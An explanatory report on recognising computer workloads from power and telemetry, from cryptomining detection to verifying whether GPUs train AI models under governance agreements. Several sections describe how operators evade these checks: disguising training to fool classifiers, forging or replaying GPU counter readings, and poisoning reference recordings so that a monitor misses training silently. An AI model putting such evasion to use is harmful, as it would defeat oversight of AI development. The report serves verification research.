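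The team measured the power of an AMD MI300X, a data-centre GPU, every one to two milliseconds. For each workload, they took all the readings above half the rated power and calculated what share fell into each band, such as 100 to 110% of the rating. They grouped 18 workloads by the similarity of these shares and found three broad groups, with few spikes, many spikes or a mixture.

These groups mix kinds of work that a verifier would want to separate. The high-spike group contained an image generator and language-model inference alongside simulations of molecules and fluids. Training runs of the language model Llama 2 fell into the same group as some of its inference runs. A program's input could also change its group. A small run of the particle-physics code MILC had few spikes, while a larger run belonged to the mixed group.

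When Jain and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model new to their system, its closest match was MILC, a physics simulation. The match was good enough for choosing a cap, which kept the 90th percentile of power readings within about 5% of the target. Across 11 programs tested in a similar way, the average error was 4%, compared with 14% for an earlier method that used mean power. But a verifier who relied on the same match would have mistaken a language model for a physics simulation. The system compares how often each power level occurs and ignores the order of the readings, so a method based on rhythms in power use might still tell the two programs apart.

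### Why mining draws steady power

A mining program feeds one guess after another into a hash function, a formula whose output is practically unpredictable. A failed guess doesn't help the miner choose the next one, so the chance of a reward rises in proportion to the number of guesses. A miner therefore earns most by keeping every chip busy day and night, which makes the power draw high and steady.

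People who secretly mine on other people's computers have the same incentive. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues looked for covert mining programs using hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title), which are registers in a processor that count events such as failed lookups in fast memory. These counters do not measure power, but a program that repeats one calculation millions of times also keeps producing the same mix of events.

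The team recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second on two laptops. They compared mining programs for 11 currencies with 11 demanding everyday tasks, including video calls, games, 3D rendering and molecular simulation. A random forest distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five seconds of data were enough. The classifier also recognised two Bitcoin mining programs it had not been trained on, because they had to carry out the same calculation as the one it had.

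The method transferred to another computer with the same processor but not to one with a different processor. Its task was also easier than finding a mine from a power meter, because the counters measured each program separately.

*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which counters on the main processor detected mining on that processor with 96% accuracy but were insufficient for detecting mining on a GPU. GPUs have their own counters, which researchers used in a 2026 experiment that included mining runs. But an intruder with full control of a machine may be able to switch off any software that reads counters.

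*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out that miners can also slow down or run unrelated calculations at the same time. Gangwal and colleagues argue that either tactic reduces the number of guesses and therefore the profit. This argument works well for thieves who want money, but less well for someone who cares more about secrecy than speed.

### A faster rhythm in the magnetic field

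The power used for mining looks steady only when it is measured slowly. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) attached a magnetic sensor costing about $3 to the outside of a computer and read it 38,400 times a second. The cable that feeds a GPU can carry 30 amps during mining, and the magnetic field around it rises and falls with the current. Because the sensor is physically separate from the computer, malware cannot switch it off.

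On an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, mining produced a clear peak at about 1.5 kHz that was absent from the other tasks the team compared, including AI training and physics simulation. The rhythm comes from the way the GPU handles guesses in batches. The chip has 28 processing units, each with about 65,500 registers, which are small stores for numbers in use. One guess takes about 80 registers, and the chip handles guesses in sets of 32, so each unit can work on 800 at a time. That makes 22,400 guesses per batch. At 33 million guesses a second, the chip completes

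33,000,000 / 22,400 ≈ 1,473 batches per second

and each batch produces a small pulse of current. The mining program in this test alternates between calculation and reading from memory. When the researchers removed either part, the peak disappeared. They concluded that other repetitive programs were unlikely to imitate it.

Xiao and colleagues tested 14 GPU models with one-second recordings of mining and of 80 other tasks, 36 of which kept the GPU more than 99% busy. They detected 98.6% of the mining recordings on average and 92.1% on the worst model. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.31% and was below 0.7% on every model. These results depended on knowing which GPU was in the computer, because the rhythm of mining varies between models. Searching the same wide band of frequencies for every model reduced detection to 90% and raised false alarms to 2.4%.

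At the average rate, a system that classified each second of data separately would raise about 270 false alarms a day. Requiring several detections in a row would remove many of them, unless one legitimate program kept triggering the alarm.

The sensor worked through a metal case, but it was only 24 cm away. A meter on a whole building would probably miss this signal, because most such meters are far too slow and the pulses from hundreds of unsynchronised GPUs would partly cancel out.

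### Looking for mines from the grid

Utilities mostly look for mines by looking for missing or unusual consumption. If a neighbourhood transformer supplies 100 kW while its customers' meters add up to 60 kW, normal losses in the wires cannot explain the gap, and somebody has probably bypassed or tampered with a meter. This comparison finds stolen electricity whatever the thief uses it for, so an inspector still has to visit the building to check for a mine.

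Malaysia has searched for illegal cryptocurrency mines on a large scale. In November 2025 its energy ministry told parliament that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to them since 2020, at 13,827 premises. The utility uses smart meters to look for irregular consumption and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. Search teams have also used drones to look for unexpected heat. The ministry's total covers only the mines that were found, not the inspections that were false alarms or the mines that the searches missed.

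Mines that pay for their electricity leave no such gap. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, had trouble measuring how much electricity American miners use because its regular surveys report sales by broad sector, which groups mines with other businesses.

In February 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that cryptocurrency mining accounted for 0.6 to 2.3% of US electricity consumption. It multiplied the American share of mining by a University of Cambridge estimate of Bitcoin's worldwide electricity use, which depends on the total number of guesses per second and the efficiency of mining machines. As a check, the agency compiled a list of 137 mining sites. The 101 with known capacity could draw a total of 10,275 MW, or about 2.3% of average US demand if they ran at full power all year. The two methods agree at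 the upper end, but neither uses meter readings to recognise a mine.

The agency also ordered mining companies to report their consumption. An industry group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, arguing that the EIA had no grounds to use an emergency procedure. A federal court in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and in March 2024 the agency agreed to withdraw it and destroy the answers it had received.

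### The mine in Sandwell

In May 2021 West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham in England, expecting to find a cannabis farm. People in the neighbourhood had reported visitors at different times of day, the building had a lot of wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had picked up considerable heat. Indoor cannabis farms have all these features, because their lamps use a lot of electricity and the growers have to get rid of the heat.

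Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The operators had bypassed the electricity meter and, according to the police, stolen thousands of pounds' worth of power. Mining itself was legal. The police seized the equipment and made no arrests at the time.

The officers correctly identified heavy electricity use but mistook its purpose. Nearly all the electricity used by lamps or computers ends up as heat in the building, so a thermal camera cannot distinguish 50 kW of lighting from 50 kW of processors.

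A power trace might have helped, and police in some countries ask utilities for consumption records in cannabis cases. Growers commonly light flowering plants for 12 hours a day, while a mine usually runs around the clock. But a grower who lit two rooms alternately could also draw nearly constant power, as could a hall of computers doing other work. In Sandwell, the customer's meter would have been little use anyway, because the stolen electricity bypassed it.

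## Detecting training from counters inside the GPU

Most of the experiments on supercomputers involved users with nothing to hide. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise deliberately disguised AI training from GPU counters, which are a chip's readings of its own power, memory and activity. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed one of the agreements that would restrict large training runs but allow inference.

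### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

The monitoring program read nine values from each GPU once a second: power, temperature, how busy the processor and the memory were, the amount of memory in use, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip. More detailed measurements can slow programs a lot. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that recognises kinds of inference with a debugging tool that makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long. The nine counters also give no direct access to a model's code, parameters or training data, which companies would want to keep secret.

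One reading a second is enough to show the repeating steps of a training run when each step lasts several seconds, but it misses faster changes within a step. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that averaging power over a second also hides short periods of decode and brief pauses while the GPU waits for the rest of the computer. The classifier therefore had to rely on slower patterns and on how the nine values varied together.

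The team made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU, with up to eight GPUs in one server. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the team had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines. The runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. Loading and starting up therefore take up a much larger share of these recordings than of a training run that lasts weeks.

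For the main test, the team cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second stretches and calculated 166 figures for each. Most are ordinary statistics such as the mean, spread and maximum, with 13 for each counter. Fifteen more measure how closely power, memory use and processor activity resemble their values 1 to 20 seconds earlier, which helps detect repeating patterns. The rest include the ratio of power to activity, the share of time the chip is idle and the growth of memory use.

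A random forest of 400 decision trees used these figures to label each stretch as training or not training. It did slightly better than another method based on decision trees, and more than eight percentage points better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted figures. The forest was evidently using combinations of figures that reveal little on their own.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two random forests. The first uses all the figures to separate AI from other work. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, which keeps it from memorising how much power a particular model draws on a particular chip.

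### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar chips

On recordings from all nine GPU models, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Its precision was 97.4%, but well over half the runs were training. Precision would be much lower at a site where forbidden training was rare.

The team kept all the stretches from one run together, so the classifier was never tested on one part of a run after training on another. It did train on other runs of the same programs, including the disguised ones, because the team ran each program about nine times on average. When the team instead left out all runs of each undisguised program in turn, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

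If the false-alarm rate applies to every half-minute stretch, a GPU doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. Requiring repeated alarms might not remove many of them, because they probably come mostly from particular kinds of inference that would keep triggering the classifier.

Gangwal's mining detector and Clark's web-page classifier both failed on unfamiliar machines. Rahman and Tajdari had better results when they tested their classifier on each of nine GPU models in turn, after training it on the other eight. It was right every time on eight of the models, and the paper gives both 99.4% and 99.8% for the B200. These tests apparently covered only undisguised work, and the new chip was mostly running programs that the classifier had seen in training on other chips. When the classifier was trained on only one GPU model, its accuracy stayed above 90% between data-centre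 chips but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre one.

The classifier was nearly as accurate with five seconds of data (98.15%) as with thirty. Five readings are too few to show much of a rhythm, so much of its accuracy probably comes from the counters' levels and the relationships between them. The nine counters include memory use and data transfers, so the result is weak evidence of what a verifier could learn from power alone.

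*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another study from 2026, analysed only the power readings of a single GPU. The researchers trained a program on recordings of Llama language models in training, with no examples of other work. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, looked similar to those recordings, while inference looked less similar. Training an image classifier also looked less similar, and training BERT, an older language model, was a borderline case. The program had therefore learned to recognise one style of training, and a verifier who used it might miss other styles.

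### Five rounds of disguise

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to disguise training and tested them against the existing classifier. They then "hardened" the classifier by adding the disguised runs to its training data, and sometimes by giving it new figures to use. By the end, they had 20 families of disguise.

After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected 100% of further runs that used it. To measure how well it detected unfamiliar disguises, the team ran a leave-one-strategy-out test. They trained the classifier on ordinary work and all but one family of disguises, then tested it on the remaining family.

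| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection before hardening | Detection after hardening, with the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
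| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Average detection in the leave-one-out test was 92.2% across all 20 families, and 95.2% without the two from round five. But an operator who could test disguises in advance would use one from the five families with detection rates below 90%. The test may also make new disguises look easier to catch than they are, because leaving out one family still leaves related ones in the training data, all invented by the same team. The detection rates for individual disguises also have no matching false-alarm rates.

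The tests on several GPUs matter most for large AI models, which developers train on thousands of chips. The GPUs exchange results as they train, which affects the readings from every chip. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognise traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine counters measures that traffic, so the classifier must have detected it indirectly, through its effects on power and activity. The tests used at most eight GPUs, all in one server. Larger runs use other kinds of connection between servers, and the team expects these runs to remain distinctive but has not tested them.

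The team also did not record inference for many users at once, which is the permitted work that a data centre serving models would mostly be doing. Wang and colleagues found that power use under such traffic can vary irregularly or stay nearly steady, depending on how requests arrive. Until someone tests the classifier on real traffic, its false-alarm rate at a working data centre is unknown.

Detection was lowest, at 43%, for a round-five family based on fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. Whether a verifier would catch a long run of this kind depends on how the misses are distributed. If the classifier misses about half the stretches in every run, a verifier who watches for an hour will still see far more alarms than permitted work would produce, but if it misses every stretch of some runs, watching those runs for longer won't help.

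Rahman and Tajdari call round five "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a company infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this would be normal under a treaty, because countries that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector and so know exactly how it worked. The reply proposes publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret and random. This would make it harder to disguise a workload only during checks, but not to disguise it all the time. On this view, the round five figures are the relevant ones for international agreements, while the earlier rounds are a better guide to a cloud company that keeps its classifier private.

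### Three times the computing

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as people learn to disguise other signals. In a typical language model, a forward pass takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about four, because it has two matrix multiplications per layer. Training a model with N parameters therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and inference about 2N. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 420 billion operations per token for training and 140 billion for inference.

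An operator can spread the extra computing over a longer period or do less training, but cannot update the whole model without it. Fine-tuning that leaves most parameters unchanged needs less extra computing, because it skips most of one of the two backward multiplications. In total, it takes about as much computing as two forward passes, rather than three.

The threefold difference helps a verifier who knows how many tokens a site has processed. If the site used three times as much energy as those tokens should need, the operator has something to explain. But a power reading contains no count of tokens. Training on one million tokens takes about as much computing as running inference on three million, and a busy GPU may draw similar power while doing either. For a site that does both with the same model,

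total operations ≈ 2N × (tokens served + 3 × tokens used for training)

If the site trains on one token for every hundred it serves, its computing rises by only 3%. To detect this, a verifier would need to predict the energy used by the permitted work to within 3%, which is difficult because energy per token changes with clock speed, batch size and prompt length.

Hiding training this way makes it slow. In this example, training gets about one thirty-fourth of the site's computing, so a run that would take the whole site a month would take nearly three years. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such disguises make no economic sense for the largest models, although they did not measure how much each disguise slowed training. The LessWrong reply objects that cost deters only people with commercial motives, since others "can pay and they can wait". A small fine-tuning job also needs so little computing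 that its owner might accept a long delay.

The team also tested whether a snapshot of a chip's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory, could show whether the chip was training a model. In 101 of 286 tests of non-training work on an H100, the arithmetic intensity fell within the range typical of training. Prefill came especially close, as expected, since it consists of the same kind of forward pass. A verifier who relied on this measure would accuse many sites that were only serving models.

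### Who controls the readings

These results assume that the counter readings are accurate. A cloud company checking its customers can usually rely on them, because the customer rents the GPU but does not control the machine's operating system. Such checks could matter for laws that require developers to report training runs above a certain size. A developer might split a run among several cloud companies to stay below that size, and the companies could uncover this only if each recognised its part as training.

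The owner of a data centre, however, controls all the software between the chip and the verifier. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the owner could report made-up values, or replay readings from permitted work while a hidden job ran. A better classifier would not help, because it would be analysing the wrong data. The paper instead tests a current probe owned by the verifier.

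Rahman and Tajdari accept the objection and list three protections that a verifier would need:

- A tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, so that the operator's software cannot substitute other values.
- Telemetry signed with a key stored in the hardware. Each message would include a fresh random number, so that the operator could not reuse old readings.
- Attested monitoring software. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software is running, which would reveal a replacement that labelled everything as inference.

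A meter outside the computer can partly check the GPU's power counter. The team compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a consumer smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. During ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 W for each extra watt the GPU reported, so the counter was tracking real consumption. But the typical error was 38 W, so a small false reading could go unnoticed.

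The plug also measured the power drawn by the rest of the computer, which the GPU counters did not. This was 68 to 80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 W during some of the disguises, which kept the computer's main processor busy. Another disguise might not have that side effect.

### How much of the hardware exists

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how signed readings could work. Each chip would hold a private key for signing, and the verifier would have a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. The main danger is that an operator with physical access to the chip could copy the private key or alter the meter before the chip signs the reading.

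O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between two levels of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly that an attack has happened but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-evident hardware might be enough under an agreement that allows regular visits, but a verifier working only from remote data would need stronger protection.

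Much existing security hardware protects a chip's owner from outsiders. Here the suspected attacker is the owner, possibly a government, who has the chip for years. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to test existing security components against that threat. Much of the work on tamper protection concerns smart cards and small controllers. AI chips are harder to seal in because they draw hundreds of watts and need powerful cooling. Major changes to chip designs could also take several years to reach production, and manufacturers would keep selling unprotected chips in the meantime.

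*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode protects a customer's work from the machine's owner. But NVIDIA says the mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, and researchers have found practical, low-cost ways to break it.

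The nearest product on the market is Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA monitoring service that became generally available in 2026. A program on the operator's computer sends GPU readings to NVIDIA, and the chip signs evidence that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, is genuine. The service checks this evidence daily or on demand, but only for the two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The signature covers the state of the firmware, while the power and activity readings still pass through software on the operator's machine. The service therefore provides part of what Rahman and Tajdari ask for, but not a protected path for the readings.

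NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the service, with the aim of finding smuggled chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This is different from checking what the chips are doing.

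The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, also concerns location, and even that has led to a dispute over feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to a congressman, NVIDIA representatives told him privately that they could do it.

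### Timing the chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid using counters. In their method, a verifier sends the GPU a problem and times the answer. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer, and the operator can't return a correct answer quickly without enough free computing power.

They tested three kinds of calculation. The first is a trial-and-error search like the one used in cryptocurrency mining. Its duration varies randomly, so the verifier needs many samples. The second is a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, which gives much more consistent times. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as most AI work. All three slowed down when the GPU was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

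A fourth test checks memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, it asks for a calculation that needs pieces from throughout the data. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When the team ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, some of the random data no longer fitted, and the verifier could detect this from the delay. An operator could keep the data in place, but the model would then run much more slowly.

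The three calculation tests run continuously, so they use extra power and slow the permitted work. The memory test has little effect on power or speed, but it takes up most of the chip's memory, which would be a major drawback for a company that needs that memory to serve models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a similar memory check as an optional addition to a system based mainly on network taps.

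Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure detection and false-alarm rates. Their method can identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip, so an identical GPU elsewhere could answer in its place. They also ran the tests alongside inference, not training. Late answers show that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, which could help enforce a rule that certain chips stay idle. But late answers would be normal at a data centre with permission to serve models.

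## Detecting training with a current probe on one GPU

A verifier who can't trust a chip's own readings can instead measure the current flowing into it, for example with a Rogowski coil, a spiral of wire that closes around a supply cable without touching the metal inside. When the current changes, the magnetic field around the cable changes too, which induces a small voltage in the coil. The operator's software can't alter the measurement, but it still controls what the chip does and therefore how much current it draws.

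*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists power measurements from outside the chip among the ways to check that a data centre is not training large models. If the available methods did not give inspectors enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, so whether a country may use its AI chips could depend on how good these measurements are.

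Two experiments published in autumn 2026 tested the same model of coil on an H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. In both, the coil went around the cable that carries power directly to the GPU card, so it missed any current the card drew through its slot in the computer.

This coil doesn't detect changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it can't distinguish a steady 300 W from a steady 600 W or directly pick up a rhythm that repeats every second. But the current also ripples at much higher frequencies, and the ripple grows or shrinks as a program moves from one phase to the next. The strength of the ripple, calculated every two milliseconds in both experiments, forms a curve called the envelope, which shows the slower rhythms.

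### Learning forbidden work or permitted work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to interpret such measurements. In the default approach, the verifier runs many kinds of permitted and forbidden work on its own chips, trains a classifier on the results and applies it to the operator's chips.

They see two weaknesses in this. The operator's models, software and chips may differ from the ones in the verifier's examples, and the operator can run any code it likes. If training normally keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator who slowed training to match inference would need twice as long, or twice as many chips. A government that badly wanted a secret model might accept that.

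The alternative is a signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the machines are doing permitted work and record the sensor's readings. After that, they rely on the sensor alone and ask to see the code again only if its readings stop matching the recordings. To hide training, an operator has to make its readings match those of a specific declared job on a specific set of machines, which is harder than making them differ from those of typical training.

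A signature check also exposes fewer secrets than permanent access to the code. A model's power draw should look much the same whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record it using harmless inputs. They would still see valuable code, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. They would also have to return whenever the operator introduced a new type of work. Even then, they might struggle to confirm that the chips were running the code they had read.

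Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware. This avoids the visit, but the recordings then have to match how somebody else's chips behave.

### A classifier for five-second traces

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp used the default approach. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second (10 MHz). The recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers and sitting idle.

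The team ran inference and three forms of training on each model. One form changed all the parameters, another changed only a small set of added ones, and the third processed several small batches before each update. The team recorded every combination ten times, reloading the model each time so that leftovers from an earlier run would not affect the result.

Their classifier has the same two stages as the one Rahman and Tajdari built for GPU counters, and uses 30 numbers per recording. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, including the share of the variation that falls in each of 14 frequency bands. The other eight describe the envelope, including how often it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None of the 30 depends on the absolute size of the current.

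To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups. They trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing. It correctly distinguished training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time, with an average F1 score of 0.955 across the three classes. Labeling every recording "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

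The very high sampling rate added little, as accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% when the team reduced the rate in steps to about 38,000 readings a second. More than 98% of the variation during AI work lies below about 20 kHz, and the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Slower and cheaper recorders might therefore work nearly as well, although 38,000 readings a second is still far more than GPU counters or ordinary building meters provide.

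Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the last part of each step, which adjusts the parameters after the forward and backward passes. For each parameter, the optimizer typically fetches the value, the adjustment that the backward pass suggests and some running averages of earlier adjustments, then does a few simple calculations and writes the results back to memory. The chip therefore spends most of this time moving data and does little arithmetic. In the trace, the current briefly fluctuates less, and more of the remaining variation is at low frequencies.

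This dip occurs when the GPU updates the model, whereas the dips in large training runs occur while many GPUs exchange results. A probe on one chip might therefore detect training even if the operator changed how the chips communicate.

However, the experiment's inference was all prefill, so the 97% figure does not cover decode. Working servers do a lot of decode, and it might be harder to tell apart from training because it is limited by memory, as the optimizer update is. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update, so the figure does not apply to stretches between updates.

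### Four disguises and what they cost

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it on the other three.

The classifier detected at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises. For the fourth, which changes only a small set of added parameters, it detected 48 to 88%, depending on the model. This general kind of disguise had also been the hardest to detect with GPU counters, where the detection rate was 43%.

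Unfamiliar disguises caused more trouble than unfamiliar models. When the classifier had seen all four disguises but not the model being tested, it detected the hardest disguise 86 to 100% of the time. A verifier can fairly easily collect examples of more models, but not of disguises it doesn't know about.

The classifier's figures summarise a whole five-second recording, so a very short event hardly changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single brief dip with the low-frequency character of an optimizer update. If the rule finds such a dip in a recording that the classifier labelled as inference, it changes the label to training. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

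They made the rule just strict enough to cause no false alarms on their undisguised recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another. They designed the rule after studying this disguise, so its 98% is weaker evidence of how well it would work against disguises designed to evade it.

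All four disguises slowed training. On the four models for which the paper reports the slowdown, training speed fell by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary training of the full model, so a job that normally takes a month would take from about six weeks to more than three months. The probe's main advantage is that an operator has to change the computation itself to hide training from it, whereas forging a GPU counter's readings need not slow training at all.

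To use the probe, the verifier needs physical access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site and that the probe would need its own protection against tampering.

### A signature check built from declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports the first test of a signature check using such a probe. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling.

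The recordings were much longer than those of Gargiulo and Kulp, who captured one kind of work at a time. A real verifier might watch a GPU for hours while hidden training starts and stops, and continuous recordings are needed to measure how soon a detector would flag the training.

The check divides the trace into five-second windows and describes each with 25 figures adapted from the earlier classifier. It then uses an isolation forest to measure how unusual each window is compared with recordings of the declared work.

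Imagine each recorded window as a point in a space with one dimension for each figure. The program picks a figure at random and divides the points into two groups at a random value. It keeps dividing the groups in this way until every point is alone, or until it reaches a set limit. A point surrounded by many similar ones usually takes many cuts to isolate, while an outlier takes only a few. One random series of cuts could be misleading, so the program makes 500 and takes the average. A new window follows the same cuts, and its score is

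score = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of cuts the window passes through and c is the number expected for a typical point. If h equals c, the score is 0.5. The score approaches 1 as the window becomes easier to isolate.

The verifier also needs a threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. Kimpson set it using a second set of recordings, one of decode and one of idling, so that 5% of their windows scored above it. The resulting threshold was 0.629, which a window exceeds if it takes less than about two-thirds of the usual number of cuts. The two sets of recordings together form the reference.

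The monitor scores the latest five seconds of data once a second and starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold. The alarm ends after five windows in a row score below the threshold. If each permitted window had an independent 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, a given group of five would contain three or more such windows about 0.1% of the time. The actual reduction in false alarms is smaller because neighbouring windows share most of their data.

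### Results on the test day

During one day of recordings, which Kimpson kept separate from the reference, the GPU alternated between declared inference and 192 training episodes lasting about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four episodes short. The monitor detected the other 188, a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step.

An alarm was already on when 47 of those episodes began. Kimpson counted them as detected because the monitor had rarely flagged the inference between episodes, but left them out of the delay figure. The classifier Kimpson trained for comparison also detected all 188 episodes.

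Another disguise ran training and inference on the chip at the same time, as two programs. The check flagged every window of this disguise and at least 99.9% of the windows in every other group of disguises. However, Kimpson measured these rates on earlier recordings, and the test day included no episodes of simultaneous training and inference, so these results are less independent than the 188 detections.

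The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the GPU was idle. This is weak evidence about how often it would raise false alarms at a company that serves models, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent less than half an hour on decode and no time on prefill. Zero alarms in that little decode is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 an hour, or 150 a day.

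Even the observed false-alarm rate would be a burden at scale. If each of 1,000 GPUs had its own probe and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 100 an hour. They could require stronger evidence before reacting, though this would delay their response. In these tests, the monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson required five flagged windows in a row.

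The margin between permitted and forbidden work was also thin. The lowest score in the hidden run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. Kimpson estimated the threshold's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recordings used to set it, and the upper end of the range was 0.641. A modest change in the equipment or the declared work might close that gap.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

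The signature check depends on recordings made on the operator's own chips. Inspectors can make mistakes, and the operator may try to mislead them. Kimpson divides the resulting failures into loud ones, where the monitor raises alarms on declared work, and silent ones, where it misses hidden training and raises no such alarms.

For example, an operator might declare decode, prefill and idling, while the inspectors record only decode. Nobody has cheated, but the reference is incomplete. What happens next depends on which recordings set the threshold:

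| Work used to fit the isolation forest | Work used to set the threshold | Simultaneous training flagged | Alarms on declared decode and idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | 100% | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | Almost constant during idling |
| Decode | Decode, idling | 0% | None |

In the second row, the forest was trained without data from an idle GPU, so it treats idling as highly unusual. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which makes it useless, but the failure is obvious. Leaving prefill out of the training data had a similar effect, with every prefill window flagged.

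The third row shows a more dangerous case. The forest still gives idling high scores, but those scores now help to set the threshold. Because only 5% of windows may exceed the threshold, it rises from 0.569 to 0.786, which is also above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, but it raised no alarms on declared work, so to the verifier it looked even better than the monitor that worked.

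A dishonest operator could make the check fail silently by training while the inspectors were recording. If the training ends up in the recordings used to set the threshold, it raises the threshold, just as idling did. With a 5% rule, the threshold reaches the scores of training once training makes up only about 5% of those recordings. At that share, the check completely missed the hidden run that most resembled inference.

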